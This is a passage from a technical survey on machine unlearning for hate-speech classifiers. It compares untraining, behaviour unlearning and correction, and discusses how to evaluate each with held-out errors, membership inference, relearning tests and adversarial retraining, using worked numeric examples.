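A model can therefore meet this definition and still classify most of the forget set correctly, as Wu and colleagues' retrained image models did. Untraining removes only what the model learned about the examples by training on them.

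How much that is depends on memorisation. For an example xᵢ with training label yᵢ, Vitaly Feldman's memorisation score is

mem(i) = Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ | f trained on D] − Pr[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ | f trained on D∖{xᵢ}].

The score is high for an oddity, such as a photograph of a cat labelled "chair", because a model that had never seen it would not give it that label. The score is low for an example that resembles many others. A related quantity, cross-influence, measures how much including one example changes the prediction for a different one. If the forget set has little influence on itself or on anything else, untraining leaves the model unchanged. If it strongly influences only itself, the model forgets only those examples. To repair a failure, a developer needs untraining to change how the model classifies other posts, which happens only when cross-influence is high.

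Models trained with differential privacy, a technique that limits how far any one record can affect the result, are an extreme case. Untraining a single post from such a model requires no work. The standard guarantee is 60 times looser for 60 posts, so the developer might have to do some work to untrain them, but each post's own influence is small by design. The model can still have learned a widespread behaviour.

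### What behaviour unlearning has to match

Triantafillou and colleagues use a different standard of comparison for behaviour unlearning. Let S^full be all the training examples that show a behaviour B, and let the forget set S contain some representative members of S^full. An algorithm unlearns B if its output, U(A(D), S, D), is indistinguishable in distribution from A(D∖S^full). The algorithm is given only S as the forget set, but it has to produce a model that looks as if it had never been trained on any of S^full.

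They offer this as a sketch and don't specify how to measure "indistinguishable", although the (ε, δ) inequalities would be one way. A bigger difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that developers often can't list S^full, and an incomplete forget set doesn't determine which behaviour it represents.

Untraining aims to delete the influence of the examples in a forget set S, while behaviour unlearning aims to remove a behaviour from the model. The two goals coincide when S already contains every training example of the behaviour. They could also coincide if removing S destroyed the structure that supports all the other examples, but this is unlikely in practice. The goals differ most when S consists of typical, unmemorised examples of a common behaviour, because untraining then requires almost no change to the model and behaviour unlearning requires a large one.

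Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the existing terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" don't make this distinction clear, because both kinds of method take a set of examples as input and the terms could describe either the procedure or its result. Deleting a data point may change nothing, change one prediction or wipe out a concept, and it is unclear which of these should count as data unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues instead define each of their own terms by a specific model to match.

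They also consider the view that papers don't need a common vocabulary as long as each one states its problem. They answer that shared terms would make it easier to compare results and choose suitable tests. For example, a test of whether an outsider can tell that a post was in the training data may confirm untraining even though the behaviour survives. This is a reasonable case for the terms, though naming the reference model would avoid most of the confusion, whatever the task was called.

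### Sixty posts out of three hundred

Suppose a classifier is trained on 10,000 posts, including 400 hateful posts about one group. Annotators labelled 100 of these correctly and 300 as normal, and the developer has found 60 of the 300. As a simplification, assume the classifier scores any hateful post about the group by the share of such posts in its training data that are labelled "hateful", and flags posts that score 0.5 or above.

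| Model to match | Training posts | Hateful posts about the group with the right label | Score for a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10,000 | 100 of 400 | 0.25 |
| After untraining the 60 | 9,940 | 100 of 340 | 0.29 |
| After unlearning the behaviour | 9,700 | 100 of 100 | 1.00 |

Perfect untraining raises the score from 0.25 to 0.29, and the classifier still misses hate against the group. The method has worked as intended, because a model retrained without those 60 posts would learn the same error from the other 240. Behaviour unlearning would fix the failure, but only if the algorithm could infer from the 60 posts what the remaining 240 have in common. Research on corrective unlearning addresses this situation, in which the developer knows of only part of the bad data.

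The 60 posts could also be examples of several behaviours. If the behaviour is "labelling hate against this group as normal", S^full contains the 300 bad posts. If it is "hate against this group", S^full contains all 400, and the reference model loses the 100 good examples that made the repair work. If it is "labelling hate as normal", S^full may also include mistakes about other groups. An algorithm given only posts and labels cannot reliably choose between these definitions, so the developer has to describe the failure as well as collect examples of it.

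She could instead keep searching for bad posts to delete. The score reaches 0.5 once 100 or fewer of the 300 bad posts remain, so she would have to find 200. Triantafillou and colleagues list the choice between finding more of S^full and relying on the algorithm to generalise as an open research question.

### When near-duplicates stay in the data

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, tested what happens when the forget set contains one example and the training data contains others much like it. They built three datasets by adding altered versions of selected target images to MNIST (handwritten digits), FMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They then removed a target and tried to reconstruct training images from the model's weights. If a reconstruction closely resembled the target, they took this to mean that the target still influenced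 the model.

After retraining from scratch on data without altered versions of the deleted examples, the reconstructions on MNIST no longer looked like the deleted digits. The reconstructions still closely resembled the deleted examples if altered versions stayed in the data. Deleting an example also had almost no effect on how well its altered versions could be reconstructed.

Xu and colleagues conclude that even retraining falls short of the original definition of unlearning, which they take to mean removing a sample's complete influence. This can't be right under the (ε, δ) definition, because a model retrained without an image is, by construction, free of any influence from training on it. Any resemblance comes from the other images, from which the model would have learned much the same thing had the deleted image never existed. In the terms of Triantafillou and colleagues, retraining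 achieved untraining but failed at something closer to behaviour unlearning. The experiment is still a useful warning to developers who delete one copy of a bad post but leave its reposts in place.

Xu and colleagues retrained without the target image and its three, five, seven or ten most similar images. On MNIST and FMNIST, where each target had five altered versions, also removing five similar images was enough to make the reconstruction differ clearly from the target. On FMNIST, this lowered accuracy by 0.5% compared with removing the target alone.

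Their text experiments used question-answering language models with one to three billion parameters, not classifiers. For each target question and answer, the training data contained 50 paraphrases. They applied eight unlearning methods to the target alone and measured the word overlap between the model's answers and the true ones. For most methods, the overlap on the paraphrased questions fell after unlearning but stayed above its level before the model had learned the material. One method over-unlearned, damaging the model's ability to answer the paraphrased questions at all. Retraining took too much computation to include, so it is unclear how much of the remaining knowledge a retrained model would also have had.

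A further test left the paraphrases out of the training data and used them only as test questions. The unlearned models could still answer them fairly well. Xu and colleagues attribute such answers to similar samples left in the training data, but this test had removed those samples. More likely, the methods suppressed the target's exact wording more than its content. Triantafillou and colleagues describe the same pattern in earlier work, where two common methods stopped a language model from producing a target answer but shifted probability to paraphrases of it.

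Results improved when Xu and colleagues added paraphrases to the forget set and random noise to the model's internal representations during unlearning. Overlap on the similar questions then fell to about its level before training, with little loss of general ability. Noise alone worked poorly because the right amount was hard to find. The counterpart for a hate-speech classifier would be to add rewordings of the 60 known posts and close matches from the training data to the forget set. Nobody has shown that this works for such a classifier, and a search for close matches would also bring in correctly labelled posts about the same group.

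### How much of the data has to go

A developer who can identify the whole of an unwanted category might still prefer not to delete all of it. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, looked for the smallest deletion that removes the category's effect. They describe the unwanted text by a probability distribution p₁ and the text worth keeping by p₂. The edited data, p, should satisfy

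KL(p₁ ‖ p) ≥ α and KL(p₂ ‖ p) ≤ ε.

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly one distribution approximates another and is zero when they are the same. The edited data must have a divergence of at least α from the unwanted text and at most ε from the rest. (This ε is unrelated to the one in the earlier definition.) This definition compares data distributions, whereas untraining and behaviour unlearning both compare models.

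They tested the idea on Jigsaw's toxic comments, using about 140,000 comments of 5 to 200 tokens. The unwanted category consisted of comments containing any of five common swear words, 8.6% of the training data. They represented each comment by TF-IDF, which gives every word or two-word phrase a number that is high if the phrase is frequent in the comment and rare elsewhere. They then deleted between 0 and 100% of the profane comments, in an order set by one of these rules:

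- distance from the average of the comments to keep;
- that distance minus the distance from the average profane comment, so that the most typically profane comments go first;
- how densely profane comments surround the comment, compared with other comments, judged by its ten nearest neighbours;
- the overall size of the comment's TF-IDF numbers;
- random choice.

After each deletion, they trained a new logistic regression classifier, which has a single layer of weights. They measured its recall on profane comments (the share of toxic ones it caught) and its macro F1 on all other comments, averaging over five random seeds.

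Recall stayed at about 0.88 until most of the profane comments had been deleted. At 80% deletion, removing the most typically profane comments first had cut recall by nearly 20 percentage points. Random deletion brought recall down to about 0.7 only at 95%. Choosing comments by their distance from the kept comments worked somewhat better than random deletion, and the other two rules worked no better than random. Macro F1 on the remaining comments barely changed up to 60% deletion, then declined gradually and dropped sharply when no profane comments were left.

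The flat recall may be partly due to the set-up. Before each training run, Allouah and colleagues cut the other comments to five times the number of profane ones still in the data. Profane comments therefore made up a sixth of the training set however many they deleted, while the set as a whole shrank. At full deletion this rule would leave nothing to train on, so they must have done something different there. The experiment is thus weaker evidence than it looks that a behaviour survives when its examples become rare.

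Their spam experiment doesn't have this problem. They deleted spam from a collection of 5,574 text messages, kept the ordinary messages and retrained a logistic regression. Recall on spam fell to 0.60 when the best selection rule had deleted 70% of the spam, while random deletion had to remove nearly 90% for the same drop. Here too, a minority of the examples preserved much of the behaviour. With images, a small neural network lost half its accuracy on cats after selective deletion of 50% of the cat pictures or random deletion of 80%.

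The ICLR 2026 version, *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal*, states in its abstract that a category's influence is often concentrated in a small subset of its examples. The 2025 results on real data support the more modest claim that a good ordering reduces the number of deletions needed, but the developer still has to find and remove half or more of the category. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) studies the same selection problem using representations from the language models Llama, Qwen and Gemma. It tests them on Jigsaw and newsgroup posts, and judges success against a model fine-tuned only on the retain set, which amounts to deleting the whole category.

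Allouah and colleagues count lower recall on the unwanted category as success, but in a hate-speech classifier this would usually be a new failure, because lower recall on profane comments means that the classifier misses more abuse. Their method could help a developer whose unwanted category consists of wrongly labelled examples, because the classifier would get worse at reproducing the wrong answers, though it might not give the right ones.

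### When forgetting leaves the failure in place

In the earlier example, a classifier misses a slur because the slur's altered spelling appears in no training post. S^full, the set of training examples that show the failure, is therefore empty, and D∖S^full equals D. The model to match is then A(D), the original classifier, which still has the failure, so an algorithm that does nothing satisfies the definition.

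The developer may have collected 50 misspelt posts from users, but those posts were never in D. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest broadening the definition to include forget sets from outside the training data, because people who work with large language models often don't know what those models were trained on. That wouldn't help here, because the reference model would still be trained on all of D.

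She could expand S^full to include every post from which the classifier learned to rely on the usual spelling, but then, as in the earlier example of ten posts, the classifier would probably miss the ordinary slur too. Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to behaviours for which removing a well-defined part of the data gives a meaningful standard. They exclude general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, which may arise from many different examples. Reliance on familiar spellings seems to be one of those abilities, so it is fairer to say that their definition doesn't apply to this failure than that it gives the wrong answer.

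Mislabelled posts form a well-defined set, but deleting all of them may not correct the classifier's behaviour. Suppose the 10,000 posts had never included the 100 correctly labelled hateful posts about the group, leaving 9,900. The developer finds and deletes all 300 mislabelled posts. Untraining and behaviour unlearning then have the same target, a model trained on the remaining 9,600 posts, but none of those posts shows what hate against this group looks like. If the only posts that mention the group are friendly, the classifier may learn to treat its name as a sign of harmlessness and keep missing the hate. It might also generalise correctly from hate against other groups, but developers can't count on that, because the BERT models tested by Röttger and colleagues judged the same sentences quite differently depending on which group they named.

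Deletion removes a wrong answer without supplying the right one. Repair therefore has a third target besides untraining and behaviour unlearning: the classifier should give correct outputs on new posts of the kind it got wrong. The nearest established field is model editing, which aims to change a particular fact or behaviour in a trained model so that the change also applies to paraphrases. Triantafillou and colleagues note that unlearning seeks to remove information, while editing seeks to replace it. They suggest that an edited model could be compared with one trained on the correct information from the start.

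For the mislabelled posts, this reference is a model trained on D with all 300 labels corrected. For the unfamiliar spelling, it is a model trained on D plus correctly labelled examples of that spelling. The developer does not need to erase anything in either case, but a person who has asked for their posts to be deleted is still entitled to untraining, however accurate the classifier becomes.

Correcting a post's label also raises the score more than deleting the post. In the original example, with 100 good posts and 300 bad ones, deleting the 60 known posts raised the score from 0.25 to 0.29. Relabelling them as hateful would give 160 correct labels out of 400, or 0.40. The developer would reach the threshold of 0.5 after correcting 100 posts, half as many as she would have to delete.

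## Measuring whether a failure has been forgotten

Untraining, behaviour unlearning and correction each aim to produce a different model, so a test that suits one can mislead about the others. A developer who wants her classifier to stop missing a kind of threat needs to know its error rate on new threats of that kind. Someone who has asked a platform to delete their posts needs evidence that those posts no longer affect the model, which an error rate can't provide.

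### Errors on held-out cases

The most direct measure of a repair is the error rate on held-out posts of the kind the classifier got wrong, which were not used in training or repair. If a classifier missed 60% of hateful posts with altered spelling before the repair and misses 15% of new ones afterwards, the repair has removed most of that failure.

The test posts have to be new, not near-copies of the training posts. Randomly splitting a template collection puts almost identical sentences in both sets, so the developer should split by template, or by author for real posts. She should also choose her settings on one group of posts and run the final test on another, because the best score among twenty settings is partly due to luck. The test also needs contrasting harmless posts, as in HateCheck.

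Unlearning papers often report "forget accuracy", the share of the forget set on which the model agrees with the training labels. A low score can mean that the model classifies these examples badly or, if the labels were wrong, that it classifies them well. Suppose the forget set holds 60 hateful posts that annotators labelled harmless, and the original classifier agrees with 57 of those labels, a forget accuracy of 95%. If the repaired classifier agrees with only six, its forget accuracy falls to 10%, but it now gets 90% of the posts right, as the developer wanted.

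If the 60 posts have correct labels and their author has asked for their deletion, a forget accuracy of 10% would mean that the classifier gets 90% of them wrong. The cause would almost certainly be over-unlearning, since a model that had never seen the posts would normally classify most of them correctly. A developer should therefore say whether the labels in the forget set are correct, and report accuracy against the correct labels.

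Even when the labels are wrong, low agreement with them indicates correction, not untraining. In the earlier example of 300 mislabelled posts, a model retrained without the 60 known ones would still agree with all 60 wrong labels, and so would a perfectly untrained model.

### How many test cases are enough

A measured accuracy p on n independent test cases has a 95% margin of error of about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

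With 20% accuracy on 200 cases, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/200) = 0.055, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 14.5% to 25.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

If one repair scores 20% and another scores 27%, each on a different set of 200 cases, the margin of error for the difference is about 8.3 points, so the 7-point difference could be due to chance. It is usually more precise to test both classifiers on the same posts and count the posts that only one gets right.

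The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. With no errors in 200 cases, it gives a margin of zero, although a classifier with a true error rate of 1.5% would make no errors in 200 cases about 5% of the time. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. A developer learns much less from 200 posts based on ten templates than from 200 unrelated posts, because a classifier tends to get all the posts from a template right or all of them wrong.

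### New kinds of phrasing

A classifier can do well on held-out cases by learning only one narrow pattern. If the developer repaired it using slurs with digits in place of letters, testing it on new posts with digits will show whether it learned that substitution, but not whether it recognizes slurs with inserted spaces or phonetic spelling. The developer has to leave at least one whole kind of alteration out of the repair and test on it afterwards to find out whether the classifier learned more than the specific substitution.

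She also needs the original classifier's error on the same kind of alteration. If the encoder could already handle inserted spaces, a low error after the repair is weak evidence that the repair helped. The repair may also have fixed its intended target even if this error is high, since the two kinds of alteration may cause errors for different reasons.

### Replayed and fresh adversarial phrasings

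Developers usually find adversarial phrasings with a search. A person or program rewords a hateful post until the classifier labels it harmless, then stores that version. After the repair, the developer can either test the repaired classifier on the stored phrasings or search for new ones that it mislabels.

Replaying the stored phrasings overstates success even if the developer kept them out of the repair. The search picked phrasings that the original classifier got wrong, many of them close to its decision boundary, so almost any change to the weights will correct some of them. The original classifier also scores 0% on them by construction, so the score can't fall after the repair.

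An attacker can also try phrasings that aren't on the old list. In an invented example, each hateful post has 50 possible rewordings, each with an independent 10% chance of fooling the original classifier. An attacker who tries them all gets 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, of posts through. The developer stores one successful rewording per post and trains the classifier on them. The repaired classifier gets every stored rewording right, so its adversarial accuracy on those is 100%, and each other rewording's chance of success falls to 2%. A new search still succeeds for about 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, of posts, so adversarial accuracy against fresh phrasings is 36%.

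A fresh test should use at least as many attempts per post as the original search, and people should check that the new versions of each post keep its meaning. The developer should report the number of attempts with the result, because the result depends on how hard the attacker tries. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of forgetting if the method was poor, and a second method may find failures that the first missed.

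Replaying is still useful for checking that a later update hasn't brought back an old error. To see how much of the apparent gain is due to the repair, the developer can retrain the original classifier with a different random seed, without the repair, and replay the same phrasings. If this copy gets 30% of them right, the first 30 points of any improvement are not evidence of a repair. The robustness test by Qiao and colleagues described earlier was in effect a replay.

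### Closeness to the retrained reference model

The obvious measure of untraining is the distance between the outputs of the unlearned model and those of the retrained reference model. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (Wu and Lim, 2026) measures this distance for language models that sort customers' requests by intent, such as asking about the timing of a transfer. It uses BANKING77, which has 77 banking intents, and CLINC150, which has 150 intents across ten domains.

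For each deletion they compared the original model, the unlearned model and a retrained reference model. Each model gives every intent a probability. The distance between two sets of probabilities, p and q, was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = (p + q)/2.

With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical outputs to 1 for outputs with nothing in common. Wu and Lim then calculated progress as

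P = 1 − (distance from unlearned to retrained)/(distance from original to retrained).

P is 0 if unlearning achieved nothing, 1 if the unlearned model matches the reference exactly, and negative if unlearning moved the model further away.

Whether forgetting could be measured depended largely on the size of the deletion. Across 20 models on BANKING77, deleting a random 5% of the training examples left a median distance of 0.035 between the original and retrained models' outputs on the deleted examples. Deleting selected clusters of similar requests raised the median to 0.150, and deleting four whole intents raised it to 0.477. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, the only model with repeat runs, the effect of deleting 5% was at most about twice the difference between models trained on identical data. Because P is calculated by dividing by this distance, it is nearly meaningless when the distance is so small.

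SimNPO, which trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely, was the best of six methods for making Qwen3.5-0.8B forget four whole intents. It reached a P of 0.59 on the 428 deleted examples and 0.57 on 160 unseen requests with the same intents, and accuracy on the other intents fell by 0.1 points.

The drop in the forgotten intents' probability was a poor guide to how closely a method matched the retrained model. In a separate comparison, SimNPO, gradient ascent (training that raises the loss on the forget set) and RMU (which disrupts the model's internal representations) removed 78%, 68% and 72% as much of that probability as retraining did. P was 0.56 for SimNPO and 0.55 for gradient ascent, but only 0.04 for RMU, which had evidently moved the probability to different answers than the retrained model had. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*,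 describes a similar weakness in image classifiers. Methods that consider only the forgotten class leave telltale probabilities on the classes most like it, and an attack can detect the unlearning by examining those classes. This mainly concerns classifiers with several labels, such as those that separate hate from threats and insults, because a two-label classifier can only move the probability to the other label.

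The retrained reference model can also correctly classify examples of intents it never trained on. On BANKING77 it did so for between 20.9% and 31.5% of the deleted examples, because the deleted intents were still available as answers and it had access to their names. Accuracy fell to zero when Wu and Lim replaced the names with meaningless codes and trained the models again. An unlearned model that never chose the deleted intents would therefore have had lower accuracy on these examples than the reference when the real names were used, and the same accuracy when they were replaced with codes.

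The list of possible answers also affects the result. When Wu and Lim offered 12 intents instead of 77, with the eight wrong alternatives picked at random, the reference model's accuracy on the deleted examples rose from 26.9% to 79.9%, and SimNPO's P fell from 0.59 to 0.32, although no model's weights had changed. A moderation model whose input includes the platform's policy and each post may be similarly sensitive to the policy's wording, so a developer should run all three models with the same policy text.

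The main limitation of this measure for a developer repairing a failure is that the reference model may have the failure too. In that case, a P of 1 shows that the failure remains after the repair.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means guessing from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. In tests of unlearning, an attacker tries to distinguish examples the model has unlearned from examples it never saw. An attacker who is right only 50% of the time does no better than chance.

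A failed attack doesn't prove that the model has forgotten an example, because the attack may have been weak. Attacks that use little compute apply one rule to every example, such as "a low loss means the model trained on this". This rule can misjudge odd examples that have a high loss even after training and easy examples that have a low loss without it. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) therefore builds a separate rule for each example.

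One study trained 256 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10's training images. It then ran each unlearning algorithm on 40 forget sets per classifier, each containing 200 images of one class, which made 10,240 unlearned models per algorithm. For every image in that class, it collected the confidence of 128 models that had unlearned the image and 128 that had never been trained on it. It rescaled each confidence c to ln(c/(1 − c)) and fitted one bell curve to each group. To attack another model, it checked which curve better explained that model's confidence in the image.

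Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two strongest algorithms, the low-compute attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which looks like near-complete forgetting. But the tailored attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times that of the low-compute attack. The algorithms ranked in much the same order under both attacks, so a low-compute attack may be good enough to choose between methods, though not to show that a method has worked.

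Forgetting too much can also expose an example. Hayes and colleagues trained the language model PaLM 2 on random strings of characters, then made it unlearn them. The membership inference attack became less successful over the first two passes of unlearning, then more successful again, and by the tenth pass it was as accurate as before unlearning began. The model's losses on the strings had become so large that they could be distinguished from those of a model that had never seen the strings. Unlearning can expose retained examples too. NegGrad+, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, made membership easier to detect for nearly 70% of the retained images Hayes and colleagues examined.

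An earlier attempt to put such attacks on a common scale was the first NeurIPS competition on unlearning, which attracted 1,121 teams between September and November 2023. Entrants had to make a classifier that guesses people's ages from photographs forget some of those people. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, explain how the organisers estimated ε, the limit in the (ε, δ) definition of unlearning. For each forgotten photograph, they compared the outputs of 512 unlearned and 512 retrained models, tried many cut-offs for separating the two groups, and kept the most successful. If a is the share of unlearned models that this attack takes for retrained ones, and b is the share of retrained models that it takes for unlearned ones, then the estimate is

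ε = max{ln[(1 − δ − a)/b], ln[(1 − δ − b)/a]}.

With δ at zero and both error rates at 10%, ε is ln 9, or about 2.2. With both error rates at 40%, it is about 0.4. A photograph's score halved with each step of 0.5 up in ε, so the first result would score one-sixteenth as much as the second. The organisers averaged these scores over the forget set, then reduced the average if accuracy on retained or test photographs was below that of the retrained models.

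Several entries beat established methods on this scale. The entry with the best forgetting score had removed 99% of the model's weights, and it also received the largest penalty for reduced accuracy. The competition data showed that matching a retrained model's average accuracy on the forget set, a very common test, is not enough. Several methods with similar gaps in forget accuracy had very different forgetting scores, since a model can match the retrained model's average while its outputs for individual photographs are quite different. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge in the competition report that approximate unlearning has little point if checking it takes far more computation than retraining.

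Membership inference is a poor test of whether a classifier has forgotten a failure. After perfect untraining of the 60 mislabelled posts, the attack fails even though the classifier still makes the mistake. If the developer instead corrects the labels of all 300 posts and retrains, the mistake should disappear, but an attacker may well be able to tell that the posts were in the training data.

### Speed of relearning

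A model can stop showing a behaviour and still retain most of what it needs to produce that behaviour. Relearning tests check for this by training the repaired model a little further and measuring how quickly the behaviour returns. For a hate-speech classifier, this matters most when the platform keeps updating it with new labels, since a few of them may repeat the old mistake.

In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) tested ten methods for making image classifiers forget a class, and restored the class without using any images. They generated random lists of numbers like those a classifier's final layer receives, and used that layer to label them. They kept the labels of the lists it classified confidently and relabelled the least certain ones as the forgotten class, reasoning that uncertain points lie near the boundaries between classes. They then trained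 only the final layer on both groups.

The table gives average accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with each of the ten classes forgotten in turn.

| Method | Forgotten class, after unlearning | Forgotten class, after relearning | Other classes, after unlearning | Other classes, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference model | 0.0% | 32.7% | 95.2% | 92.4% |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1% | 96.2% | 92.4% | 88.2% |
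| DELETE | 0.0% | 95.2% | 95.0% | 90.8% |
| SalUn | 8.4% | 80.9% | 94.2% | 89.6% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 33.2% | 94.3% | 91.1% |
| Negative Gradient+ | 0.0% | 23.1% | 88.6% | 86.3% |

DELETE and SCRUB look equally good before relearning, but DELETE had kept nearly all the information needed to recognise the class. The retrained reference model is an essential control because it recovered to 32.7% even though its original training had excluded the class, presumably because features learned from trucks, for example, also help to recognise cars. SCRUB's recovery to 33.2% is therefore not evidence of incomplete forgetting. Negative Gradient+ recovered less than the reference, but its accuracy on the other classes was already more than six points lower.

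Dehghani and colleagues compute a relearning score, 2g(1 − l)/(g + 1 − l), where g is the gain on the forgotten class and l is the loss on the other classes. They then subtract the reference model's score for the same class to get the excess. The largest excess in any class was 0.77 for Bad Teacher, 0.75 for DELETE and 0.12 for SCRUB.

A failed attempt at relearning doesn't show that the information is gone. When DELETE removed five classes at once from a CIFAR-100 model, a relearning method that used no images recovered none of them, but an existing attack that used five real images of each class brought accuracy on them back to 39%.

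Wu and Lim's relearning tests on text gave less clear results. They trained three models for up to 25 steps on 1, 5 or 20 examples of each forgotten intent. The unlearned version of Apertus-8B began with a lower average probability for the right intent than the retrained version (0.326 against 0.429), but gained about 0.16 more on average over the 25 steps. The unlearned version of Qwen3.5-9B began higher than its retrained version (0.614 against 0.477) and gained about 0.05 less, but its gain was larger as a share of the maximum possible gain. Readers need the starting probability to interpret a relearning result, because a model that never forgot properly can otherwise look like one that relearns quickly.

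### Adjacent and remote retained data

Forgetting should leave the classifier's other abilities intact. Any damage to them usually appears first in the adjacent retain set, the retained posts most like the forget set. After a repair for missed slurs, this set would include posts that quote slurs to condemn them and posts that use them in a reclaimed sense. Retained posts unlike the forget set, such as football chat, mostly show whether the repair has damaged the classifier as a whole.

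A single accuracy figure for all retained data can hide a large drop on adjacent posts. Suppose 300 of 9,700 retained posts are adjacent, and a repair cuts accuracy on them from 95% to 65% but leaves accuracy on the rest unchanged. Accuracy on the whole retain set falls by only 0.9 points, so the repair would pass Wu and Lim's benchmark, which allows a drop of up to two points. The developer should report adjacent and remote results separately and measure both on new posts, because many unlearning methods train on the retain set again and can raise accuracy there by memorising it.

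Choosing the adjacent set involves judgement. A search for similar wording will find posts with the same slur but may miss differently worded posts about the same group, which a repair can also affect. Comparing error rates across groups, as fairness measures do, is a further check.

### Why one run is not enough

A margin of error calculated from test cases applies only to the model tested. The same repair may work much better or worse with another random seed.

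With one seed, 19 of the 20 models in Wu and Lim's study met their standard for SimNPO on BANKING77. When they repeated the test on five models with a second seed, P fell from 0.34 to 0.04 for OLMo-3-7B and from 0.28 to −0.18 for Qwen3-4B, but stayed close to its first value for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Gradient ascent looked almost as good as SimNPO in the first run on Qwen3.5-0.8B, where it reduced the distance to the reference by 0.332. Over nine combinations of seeds and deleted intents, its average reduction was 0.114, and Wu and Lim could not rule out a true average of zero.

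Testing on different targets matters as much as testing with different seeds. On CLINC150, SimNPO with its BANKING77 settings moved the model away from the reference. After retuning, SimNPO reduced the distance by an average of 0.022 across 48 intents, with a 95% interval from −0.045 to 0.090.

Suppose a developer repairs a classifier five times, each with a different random seed, and measures error rates of 12%, 15%, 18%, 21% and 34%. The mean is 20%, and the standard deviation is 8.5 points. With so few runs, the 95% margin for the mean is 2.78 × 8.5/√5, or about 10.6 points, nearly twice the margin from testing one model on 200 cases. She would need more runs to narrow this margin, since more test cases would hardly change it.

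Each run should start from a separately trained original model. The NeurIPS organisers saved computation by applying each entry many times to a single original model, but their later tests showed that this had underrated one of the leading entries. A developer who compares her repairs with a retrained reference also needs several such references, to see how much they differ from one another.

### When the measures disagree

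In this invented example, a classifier misses hateful posts that use coded words for a group, because annotators labelled 300 such posts harmless. The developer has found all 300 and tries three repairs. Repair A uses strong gradient ascent on the 300 posts. Repair B trains the classifier on new, correctly labelled posts that contain the same coded words. Repair C is an unlearning method designed to imitate retraining. The figures are averages over several seeds.

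| Measure | Original | Repair A | Repair B | Repair C | Retrained reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate missed, known coded words | 80% | 9% | 4% | 27% | 28% |
| Hate missed, new kinds of code | 82% | 14% | 48% | 33% | 34% |
| Distance from the reference | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Accuracy of membership attack | 78% | 74% | 81% | 53% | 50% |
| Mislabelled posts needed to restore the failure | – | 10 | 120 | 80 | 85 |
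| Accuracy on harmless posts about the group | 93% | 62% | 94% | 92% | 92% |
| Accuracy on unrelated posts | 95% | 94% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

B does best on the known words, A does best on new codes, and C is closest to the reference and most resistant to the membership attack. A has low miss rates because it flags posts about the group regardless of what they say, which shows only in its 62% accuracy on harmless posts about the group. Ten mislabelled posts are also enough to undo A's unlearning.

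If the 300 posts came from people who had asked for their deletion, C would be the best choice, even though it misses over a quarter of hateful posts. If the platform only wants to catch coded abuse, B is better for the code words it has learned, but it still misses almost half of the posts with new codes. The developer could train B or C further on several kinds of code, holding out at least one other kind for the next test.

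## Retraining on adversarial phrasings

Repair B taught the classifier new coded words by training it on correctly labelled posts that contained them. Researchers call this adversarial training when the added posts are adversarial phrasings and the training set still includes the ordinary data. They first used it on image classifiers in 2014, and it has become a standard defence for text classifiers too. Developers can usually expect a large improvement on phrasings like those they add, but it is much less certain that the improvement will extend to other phrasings or last through the classifier's next update.

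### Training on the worst rewording

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on posts as people wrote them. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the most damaging rewording of each post. Omar and Mohaisen (2022), in *Making Adversarially-Trained Language Models Forget with Model Retraining*, give the standard objective, which amounts to

minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ max ℓ(θ; x′, yᵢ), with the maximum taken over every x′ in R(xᵢ).

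Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, xᵢ is a training post, yᵢ is its label, and R(xᵢ) is the set of permitted rewordings, including the post itself. Permitted rewordings keep the post's meaning, so the label stays the same. The inner maximum selects the version that the classifier handles worst, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to handle it better.

In an invented example, a hateful post has three permitted versions that score 0.93, 0.70 and 0.31. The loss on a hateful post is −log p, where p is the score, so the losses are 0.07, 0.36 and 1.17. Training uses the third version because it has the highest loss. After the update, the scores are 0.95, 0.62 and 0.80. The second version now has the highest loss, 0.48, so the next round of training uses it.

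Nobody can check every rewording. A post of 20 words with five synonyms for each has about 3.7 quadrillion versions. Programs therefore look for a bad version instead of the worst one, usually in these steps:

1. Delete each word in turn and see how far the score moves, to find the words that matter most to the verdict.
2. Replace the most important word with words of similar meaning and the same part of speech, and discard any version whose overall meaning has drifted too far.
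3. Stop if the verdict changes. Otherwise, keep the most damaging replacement and go on to the next word.
4. Add the successful version to the training data with the original post's label, and train on old and new posts together.
5. Search again, this time against the updated classifier.

To save computation, many developers search for adversarial phrasings only once and train on that fixed collection, which leaves the classifier vulnerable to phrasings a second search would have found.

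These steps all keep the original posts in the training data, where they still contribute to the loss. The added posts teach the classifier something the original posts didn't, as in the earlier example of a slur with an altered spelling.

Adding posts works well when the failure comes from a gap in the data. It works less well when the failure comes from mislabelled posts, because those posts still train the classifier to make the mistake. If a later update drops the new posts but keeps the mislabelled ones, the mistake could return.

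### Fine-tuning on HateCheck

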